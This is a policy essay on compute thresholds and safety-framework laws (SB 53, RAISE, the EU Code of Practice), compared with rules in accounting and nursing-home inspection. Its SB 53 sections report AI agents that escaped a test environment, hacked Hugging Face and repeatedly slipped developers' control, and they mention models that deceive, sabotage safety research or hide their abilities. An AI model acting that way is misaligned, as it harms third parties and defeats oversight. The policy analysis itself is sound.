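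Training compute can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text, if the developer publishes both. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (another name for a weight) and each token (a word or piece of a word). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that the research group Epoch AI lists.

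Many developers publish neither set of facts, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model it estimated at 6 × 10²⁵ operations could easily be above California's threshold.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP but rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of them. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. That works out at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵, but Epoch AI counted the model as at the threshold because it outperformed an earlier model already placed there.

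### Too many models and too few

The thresholds are becoming outdated in two ways that call for opposite changes. The first is that companies keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the compute used for leading models has grown by four or five times a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the world's largest model would be only a tenth of the largest model's compute about a year and a half later. Only four models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, and 24 had by the end of 2024.

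Kumar and Manning projected the industry's future compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table compares their median forecasts with Epoch AI's published count, which runs only to mid-2025. The ranges in brackets are the forecasts' 90% intervals.

| Line | Count, mid-2025 | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Forecast, end of 2028 |
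|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above the lower threshold was slightly behind the forecast. At a pace of nine new models per half year, it would reach about 42 by the end of 2025, well within the forecast range. Only two models were counted above the higher threshold, one of them based on a speculative estimate, and that is too few to test the forecast for it. Epoch AI's own projection is about 30 models above the higher threshold by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

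Not all of these models will be regulated, since some are older than the rules and others never reach Europe or California. Even so, the number of models affects the workload of the people who have to read the paperwork. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission has 36 members, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the forecast for the end of 2026 comes to about two models for each of them.

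Thresholds also age because a given amount of compute produces more ability every year. Suppose a dangerous ability took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third of the previous year's amount each year. It would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is below both thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" for reasons like this one.

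*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. A government that restricted compute might therefore slow the progress that makes its threshold less effective. But current laws only attach duties to large training runs, so they do little to slow experiments.

Raising the threshold would bring the number of covered models back down, but it would also exempt more small, capable models. Lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold can correct both problems.

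### Capable models under the line

The laws count compute used in training, but developers also increasingly improve results by using more compute during inference, when somebody uses the model. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer, it will succeed 89% of the time with no additional training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold laws and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

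Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, has a similar effect. A company might use 10²⁶ FLOP to train the large model, 10²⁴ to generate answers and 5 × 10²⁴ to train the small one. Under the EU Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the small model's total. That total is 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, although the small model may have inherited much of the large one's ability.

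*Beyond Training* summarizes work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to build a leading model under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using unusually large amounts of computing power for inference. All four also have ordinary commercial uses. Distilled models, for example, are cheaper to run. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company is using these methods to avoid the law or to save money.

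If many companies stopped just short of a threshold, we would expect a cluster of models slightly below it, much as accountants sometimes find profits clustered just above a target. Public estimates are too rough to show this, because an estimate that can be off by a factor of two can't distinguish a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

California adds a developer's later fine-tuning to the original training, so a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first stage and 3 × 10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning crosses the threshold. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones.

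A company that changes somebody else's model is a harder case. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which here is less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A company could therefore fine-tune a powerful model to be better at hacking and stay far below the limit.

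Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately either, so neither its list nor its forecast would show how many such models there are.

### Why governments still use compute

Despite these faults, computing power is the most convenient measure. Before training starts, a developer knows how many chips it will use and for how long, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Tests of what a model can do are possible only once there is a model to test. Training on this scale also needs huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the rest of the industry low. That argument weakens as the largest models move further above the threshold.

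Compute probably works best as a first filter. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using it to identify models that need closer evaluation, then judging their danger by other evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that any threshold puts a sharp boundary on risks that vary continuously, so lawmakers have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure. In Kaplow's terms, a compute threshold is a rule that is very easy to apply, and its main drawback is that lawmakers have to keep rewriting it.

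### Repairs to the lines

The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, but it may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users. These provisions address models that the threshold wrongly includes or excludes, but they depend on officials having the time and skill to argue about individual models.

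Another remedy is to let regulators change the threshold without a new law. The Commission can change the EU's number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the American order required the Commerce Department to replace 10²⁶ with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. A yearly review would have been too slow for the EU threshold between 2023 and 2024, when the number of models above it grew sixfold.

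Kumar and Manning examined a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest model so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the number in a given year could be anywhere from 6 to 35.

Their rule would eventually exempt new models that are just as dangerous as ones it had covered. With Grok-3 at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, so GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, would be covered. Once somebody trained a model larger than 6.4 × 10²⁶, a new model the size of GPT-4.5 would be exempt. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' training runs, which is often secret.

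Counting inference compute would address the most obvious gap in training thresholds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's potential should include it. But a developer can't know in advance how much compute its customers will use on a question, so the number would no longer be fixed before training ends. A law could instead set a standard amount of inference for safety tests. This would measure ability more fairly but would require testing every model near the threshold.

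The remaining option is to add a second condition. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares a university or small company that manages one large training run. But revenue measures whether a developer can afford the paperwork, and a well-funded laboratory with little to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and still face only the lighter duties. A condition based on capability would track the danger more closely, but regulators would then face the difficulty that Anthropic had with its threshold for AI research, when it struggled to say whether its model had passed a test it had written itself.

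## Laws that hold companies to their own wording

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves it to developers to define dangerous capabilities. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so a company that breaks its framework also breaks state law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states.

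### What SB 53 requires

The framework duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must:

1. write a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, among them its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company;
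2. publish the framework and comply with it;
3. review it at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days;
4. publish, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part;
5. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

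The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has complied, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and violations include failing to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

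The act specifies dates and headings but leaves the content to the company. One developer might promise that outside experts will test every model for at least 30 days, and another that it will "draw on external expertise where appropriate". Both have described how they use outside assessors. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the act increased the obligation of these documents and gave courts final authority over them, but each company still chooses their precision.

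### The reward for vague wording

A company that expects state lawyers to read its framework has a reason to word it loosely, because an exact promise makes a breach easier to prove. Suppose a company aims for 30 days of outside testing and falls short in one release out of ten. If the framework promises 30 days, the Attorney General can prove every shortfall, and the maximum penalties average $100,000 per release. If it promises "appropriate" testing, a court might find a breach in only one of every ten shortfalls, which lowers the average to $10,000 for the same amount of testing.

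These are small sums for the companies involved. A million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer the duties cover, and delaying a popular model by a few weeks could easily cost more. The fine alone therefore gives companies little reason either to write vaguely or to comply. A public lawsuit and a demand for internal documents probably worry them more. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

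SB 53 also lets companies lawfully escape an exact promise by amending their frameworks. A company that expects to fall short of its promised 30 days can change the number to 20 and publish its reasons. On a plain reading, it could amend the framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the amendment four weeks later, though the report accompanying the model would have to summarize what the company did to fulfill its framework. Exact wording is therefore riskiest for a company that doesn't notice when its practice no longer matches its framework.

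### Frameworks before and after January 2026

It is hard to tell whether the act has made frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues scored documents that companies wrote before it took effect, and the loosening they noticed at Google and xAI also came before then. Those two companies may have been anticipating the law, but neither gave a clear reason for the change. OpenAI kept its April 2025 wording into 2026 and started rewriting it only in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

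Anthropic now has two safety documents, and SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework applies to only one of them. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that sabotage their developers or escape control. It designated this text as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The state therefore can't fine Anthropic for missing a date in its Roadmap, which belongs to the voluntary policy. Falsely claiming to have met the date would be riskier, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

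There is a good argument for keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal framework. If the 2023 policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, finishing a round of tests three days late could have counted as a violation, and a sensible lawyer would have advised the company never to write down a three-month limit. A separate voluntary policy lets the company keep setting goals with deadlines. The drawback is that the state can no longer enforce the promises that get the most public attention.

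Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Karnofsky says the rewrite took about a year, so it began well before Newsom signed the act, and Karnofsky's stated reasons for it have little to do with California. If legal liability discourages precision, one would expect companies to move exact dates into voluntary documents, as Anthropic did, but one company's choices are weak evidence.

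### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, and the dispute was about what the company's own framework meant. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, its first model to be treated that way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning level on all three tests, which covered hacking competitions, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network.

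OpenAI's framework rules out releasing a model classified as High without safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put some of these safeguards in place before releasing a model. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group meant safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

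OpenAI replied that the complaint misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the report released with the model. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

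Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depended on long-range autonomy, for which the company admitted it had no definitive test. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking because it couldn't rule the ability out, but it left out the extra safeguards because its tests had not demonstrated autonomy.

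In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. SB 53 excuses a company that makes a reasonable, good-faith statement about its compliance, but the penalty section has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide what the framework had required, and ambiguous wording would help the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the act lets each company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

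The dispute may also discourage caution. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by calling the model High before it had to. A company that wants to avoid such complaints could wait for definitive evidence, which may come late for many dangerous abilities.

### The break-in that the act did not cover

The same critics raised a second question about OpenAI's wording in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical, which would have required a halt to development. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading. OpenAI did not confirm a Critical model until September, when it named Astra.

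The act's reporting rules did not help either. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state concluded that the attack fell below the reporting threshold, and the public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. In the last round of amendments, legislators had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They had also taken the risk assessments of internal models out of public view. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, says Governor Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed a narrower one instead.

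In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that took over another company's computers to run its own programs without accessing anything confidential.

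### The state's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws much older and broader than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the introduction does not mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct that SB 53 penalizes, but it uses the allegation mainly to argue that OpenAI misled people when it assured them that it tested its models under strict control. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices.

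The suit weakens the incentive to write vaguely. A loosely worded framework is hard to violate under SB 53, but under a law against misleading the public, a vague assurance of careful oversight can itself be the offense if the company's practice was careless. The broad law also covers events that nobody foresaw, as the general ban in the Treaty of Rome was meant to do. The drawback is that nobody can say in advance how much monitoring a court will consider enough.

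Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies four days earlier, also under the unfair competition law. Private groups cannot bring a case for penalties under SB 53. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies that describe the dangers frankly may be quoted in court, which gives them another reason to say less.

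### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same compute threshold and revenue limit as California's act and also leaves large developers to write their own frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two acts with a similar one in Illinois because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

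New York is more exact than California about time, requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not learn of an incident. New York's definition also shares a weakness with California's, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground.

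The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports.

### The EU's Code of Practice

Europe also has companies write their own frameworks, but it gives them more instructions, and a regulator reads the result. The EU's AI Act requires, in very general terms, that developers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce that risk. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

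That chapter has ten commitments. A signatory must set measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain why they are suitable. It must add a safety margin that allows for the limits of its tests. The Code gives no number for the margin, so a company doesn't have to promise a figure it can't calculate. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 with its sixfold margin.

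The drafters made the security requirement less precise. Under the March 2025 draft, companies would have had to protect unreleased weights to at least the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The final text lets each company define its own security goal, which must account for outside attackers and insiders. An appendix still lists specific controls, but a company may replace them with others that achieve the same purpose. An outsider could have measured every company against RAND's level, whereas the Commission's AI Office now has to judge whether each company's goal is ambitious enough.

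The Code's exact requirements mainly concern information. A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of finalizing it and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may see only a summary.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, following the Code |
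| Who reads it | The public, apart from redactions | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Commission promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine them is only four months old, so no court has had time to rule on what a "suitable" risk level is. For now, the meaning of the Code depends on private conversations between companies and officials.

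### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should begin with broad principles, supervise companies closely, and add rules as safety practice matures. A principle here is close to what Kaplow calls a standard. For example, the principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" leaves each company to work out how to meet it.

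Schuett and colleagues don't want every rule to be equally flexible. They reviewed nine safety practices and found that governments could already list the facts a developer should report about a model. For preventing misuse, they would rather set a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and let companies choose the methods. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on training with human feedback, but newer research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behavior internally might work better. A law that prescribed training with human feedback would have locked in the older method.

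The proposal depends just as much on supervision. Regulators would need powers to investigate, and perhaps offices inside the companies. They might require a safety case before each release. Independent testers would check the companies' claims. Regulators would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind this advice, among them that the risks are poorly understood, that companies know more than regulators, and that the few large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The crucial one is that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This seems reasonable, since an inspector can notice a hole in a safety case without being able to write a better safety case. Schuett and colleagues concede that another assumption, that companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, doesn't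 clearly favor either principles or rules. A company that would abuse a principle might also game a rule. They say more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

California's experience with incident reports supports their warning against too much detail too early. In 2025, legislators tried to specify which incidents mattered, and within a year the first big one fell outside the definition. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports their other condition. The company wrote an unclear requirement and interpreted it itself, and no supervisor could settle the meaning before the model came out.

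The main objection is that governments lack enough of the expert staff and company access that supervision requires. Schuett and colleagues accept this and so call for more capacity. But a legislature can pass a principle in a day, while a team that can evaluate a safety case takes years to assemble. Until that team exists, companies judge their own compliance. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), just over three months before it had to start supervising some of the richest companies in the world. The Commission's evaluation unit is large by comparison, with 36 people.

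Getting access to company information may be the harder problem. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that "far more is required". The state also says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the Attorney General was still asking for the details despite having subpoena powers.

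Exact rules could help most here. Even a small office without technical experts can easily check whether a company handed over an unredacted document within five days, and the document gives experts something to work on when they arrive. The European Code already combines exact duties to share information with looser duties to be safe. New York will get reports quickly under its 72-hour deadline, but it will also need people who can tell a minor fault from the first sign of a serious one.

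## Direct comparisons of exact and loose wording: accounts, nursing homes and ceasefires

The record of AI commitments covers little more than three years and rarely allows a fair comparison of two wordings. Anthropic and xAI, for example, differ in staff, money and habits as well as wording, and each chose its own. Researchers in other fields have come closer to a fair comparison. They have asked financial executives to apply a more or a less exact accounting standard, compared nursing-home inspectors who used 31 standards with others who used more than a thousand rules, and had people edit a document from general or detailed instructions. Researchers cannot run experiments on ceasefires, but they have tried to account for how hard each peace was to keep.

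### A lease just under the line

A company that needs a machine can borrow money to buy it or lease it. If it borrows, the debt appears on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. Until 2019, American accounting standards also treated a lease that closely resembled a purchase (a "capital lease") as a debt, while other leases stayed off the balance sheet. Managers often wanted to keep leases off the balance sheet because a company with less debt looks safer to lenders and investors.

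The American standard relied on numerical tests, which accountants call bright lines. A lease counted as a capital lease if it lasted at least 75% of the machine's useful life, or if the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the machine's price. A lease also counted if it passed ownership to the customer or let the customer buy the machine cheaply. The international standard used similar tests with looser wording, such as whether the payments amounted to "substantially all" of the machine's value.

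Suppose a machine costs $1,000,000 and lasts ten years. A company leases it for seven years, or 70% of its life, which is below the first threshold. The company pays at the end of each year. At 8% interest, payments of $1 a year for seven years are worth about $5.21 today.

| Yearly payment | Value of all payments today | Share of the machine's price | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
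| $173,000 | $900,700 | 90.1% | $900,700 |
| $172,000 | $895,500 | 89.5% | None |

Cutting the rent by $1,000 a year removes about $900,000 of debt from the accounts. The leasing company could recover the $1,000 through a charge based on how much the customer used the machine, because the test ignored such charges.

Managers exploited the lease standard to move debt off the balance sheet, as Jamal and Tan (2010) note in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*. Holmes thought people could come as close to a legal line as they liked, so he might not have objected. But the test existed to show readers how much a company owed, and a company owes nearly the same amount whether its contract commits it to 89.5% or 90.1% of the price. It would be hard to argue that only the higher figure is "substantially all" of the price.

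Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, compared exact and loose wording in two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the less precise standard, the executives were less inclined to choose the accounting treatment that flattered the company, and they agreed with each other more. The greater agreement is the more surprising result, since the usual argument for a precise rule is that everyone will apply it in the same way.

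Executives may decide differently in an experiment than when their own company's debt is at stake. The evidence from real companies is less encouraging. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined companies in Australia and the United Kingdom around the time they switched to international standards, and included an additional test on Canada. Neither dropping the bright lines nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle led them to report materially more capital leases.

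The two findings may be compatible. In an experiment the researcher writes the lease, but a real company negotiates its own and can design the lease to pass whatever test it expects its auditor to apply. Accountants who had used 90% for years may also have kept using it as a rule of thumb after it was removed from the standard.

From 2019, new standards in both systems required companies to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet. The standard-setters stopped trying to describe which leases resembled purchases and used a broader category with a fairly clear boundary. This is close to what Canfil calls a general term, as opposed to a vague one.

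### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

After a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment. In the United States, meanwhile, officials kept splitting broad standards into narrower ones because industry, consumer groups, lawyers and legislators had all asked for tighter wording. Most American inspectors ended up checking more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

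Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the two systems in *The Politics of Legalism*. They had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, and at first they apologized for them to American officials. They then tested the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse working alone and the government's team of two or three inspectors rated each home at the same time, with no discussion between them. For each standard, both sides chose between "met", "action required" and "urgent action required".

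The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement, and rose to 0.96 after the two sides compared notes. Even when rating how homelike the environment was, they agreed in 88% of homes before talking and 94% afterwards.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite set these results beside three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

| Where | Homes | Agreement between the teams |
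|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | Both cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Both cited 58% of the deficiencies found |
| Tennessee | 21 | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |

The second team in Tennessee also found twice as many deficiencies as the first, although the homes had just been warned. The New York and Massachusetts teams did best, perhaps because they were in the homes at the same time.

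These percentages make the gap look bigger than it is. The American figures count only the violations that somebody cited, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home was doing well. If two teams each cite 25 out of 1,000 rules and have ten in common, they agree on only 25% of the 40 rules that either cited, but give the same answer on 970 of the 1,000. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this point by showing that fewer than half the homes got a "met" on 12 of the 31 Australian standards, and that the raters agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones. So the Australian agreement is genuine, but nobody can say exactly how much higher it was than the American agreement.

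A study within Wisconsin avoids some of the differences between the countries. Its researchers wrote a quality measure with only 11 criteria, and pairs of nursing-home professionals who used it in nine homes reached a reliability of 0.78. It seems that American professionals could judge care consistently when they had a short list. In a larger sample of 65 homes, the scores barely correlated (0.12) with the number of violations that government inspectors had cited.

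#### Why the short list worked better

The researchers watched 103 inspections in the two countries. The first part of their explanation is that nobody can keep a thousand rules in mind. One American inspector said that colleagues used about 10% of the rules repeatedly and never cited most of the others. Teams often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. After they had written up the problems, the team leader marked all the remaining rules as met without reading them.

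The Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They listed good and bad points for each. If they had no evidence on a standard, they had to find some, because they would have to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

The long list also gave American inspectors more discretion, though legislators had wanted to give them less. For the same fault, an inspector could cite a rule the home had broken before, and so record a repeat violation, or cite a minor rule whose breach had no real consequences. She could also cite both, or look less carefully and cite neither.

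Detailed procedures were also easier to game. If inspectors judged a home's activities by counting who attended, staff could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the numbers. Administrators described keeping records that matched the inspectors' forms, which one called "paper compliance without real compliance". Another said, "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." The Australian managers didn't know in advance what inspectors would look at, so they had less opportunity to stage compliance.

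Some of the Australian advantage came from asking about results. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food even if they never agree on what good food is. The temperature of the food is easier to measure, but it's also easier to get right on the day of the inspection. Rules about methods can also put an inspector in an awkward position. In Chicago, an official found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which the regulations banned. Neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them, so he let it pass but warned the managers that another inspector might not.

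#### What held the loose words together

The Australian standards were loosely worded, but the people using them had worked hard to agree on what they meant. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. When 410 directors rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of the ratings on average. In Kaplow's terms, Australia had moved much of the effort from drafting to training and discussion, so an outsider who read only the text would have missed most of what made the standards work.

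The study has limits. The two countries differed in more than wording, since Australian homes were smaller and their owners seldom went to court. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states rated homes differently. They point out that inspectors can agree and still be wrong, just as everyone who uses a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long gets the same wrong answer. Most importantly, the 0.93 measures how consistently people judged the homes, not whether homes obeyed broad standards more often than they would have obeyed exact rules.

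### Instructions for editing a document

Experiments on ordinary tasks can measure obedience more directly. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document. They created eight groups by varying whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether somebody would review the work.

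The editing task let the researchers separate compliance from performance, the quality of the work beyond what the instructions require. An editor told to correct the spelling complies by doing so, but a more conscientious one might also fix a confusing sentence. Likewise, an AI company can run every test it promised and still ignore a worrying result from outside those tests.

Boussalis and colleagues found that detailed instructions improved performance compared with vague ones. They had expected detailed instructions combined with review to increase compliance but damage performance and trust, because people would do only what the list required. They had expected detail combined with an appeal to good faith to do better. They suggest that their finding applies to work where people need information and guidance, as editors do. Much AI safety work is probably like that for a company new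 to it, but the finding may apply less to a company whose researchers know more than the people writing the instructions.

Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that participants complied with rules and standards to a similar extent when they had no information about social norms. When they had that information, rules and standards had different effects. An experiment that tests wording alone may therefore miss much of its effect, because people in an industry usually know what their competitors are doing.

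Ambiguity did much more harm in paid experiments with 3,226 American online workers. It substantially reduced compliance, apparently by weakening people's disapproval of those who bent the rule. Seeing others bend or break the rule also reduced compliance, but seeing others obey it did not increase compliance. An ambiguous rule and a bad example together reduced compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that many people comply until they get an excuse not to. Google and xAI both softened their frameworks in 2025, and these results suggest that one company's example could weaken another's compliance even if the other's wording stayed exact.

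The results for these workers seem to conflict with those for the financial executives, who behaved better under the looser text. This may be because the executives are used to having auditors, regulators and shareholders question their judgment, while an anonymous online worker risks little by choosing a convenient reading.

### Ceasefires

States that have just fought a war have strong reasons to distrust each other, and usually no court can enforce their agreements. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, asked whether the content of those agreements affects how long peace lasts.

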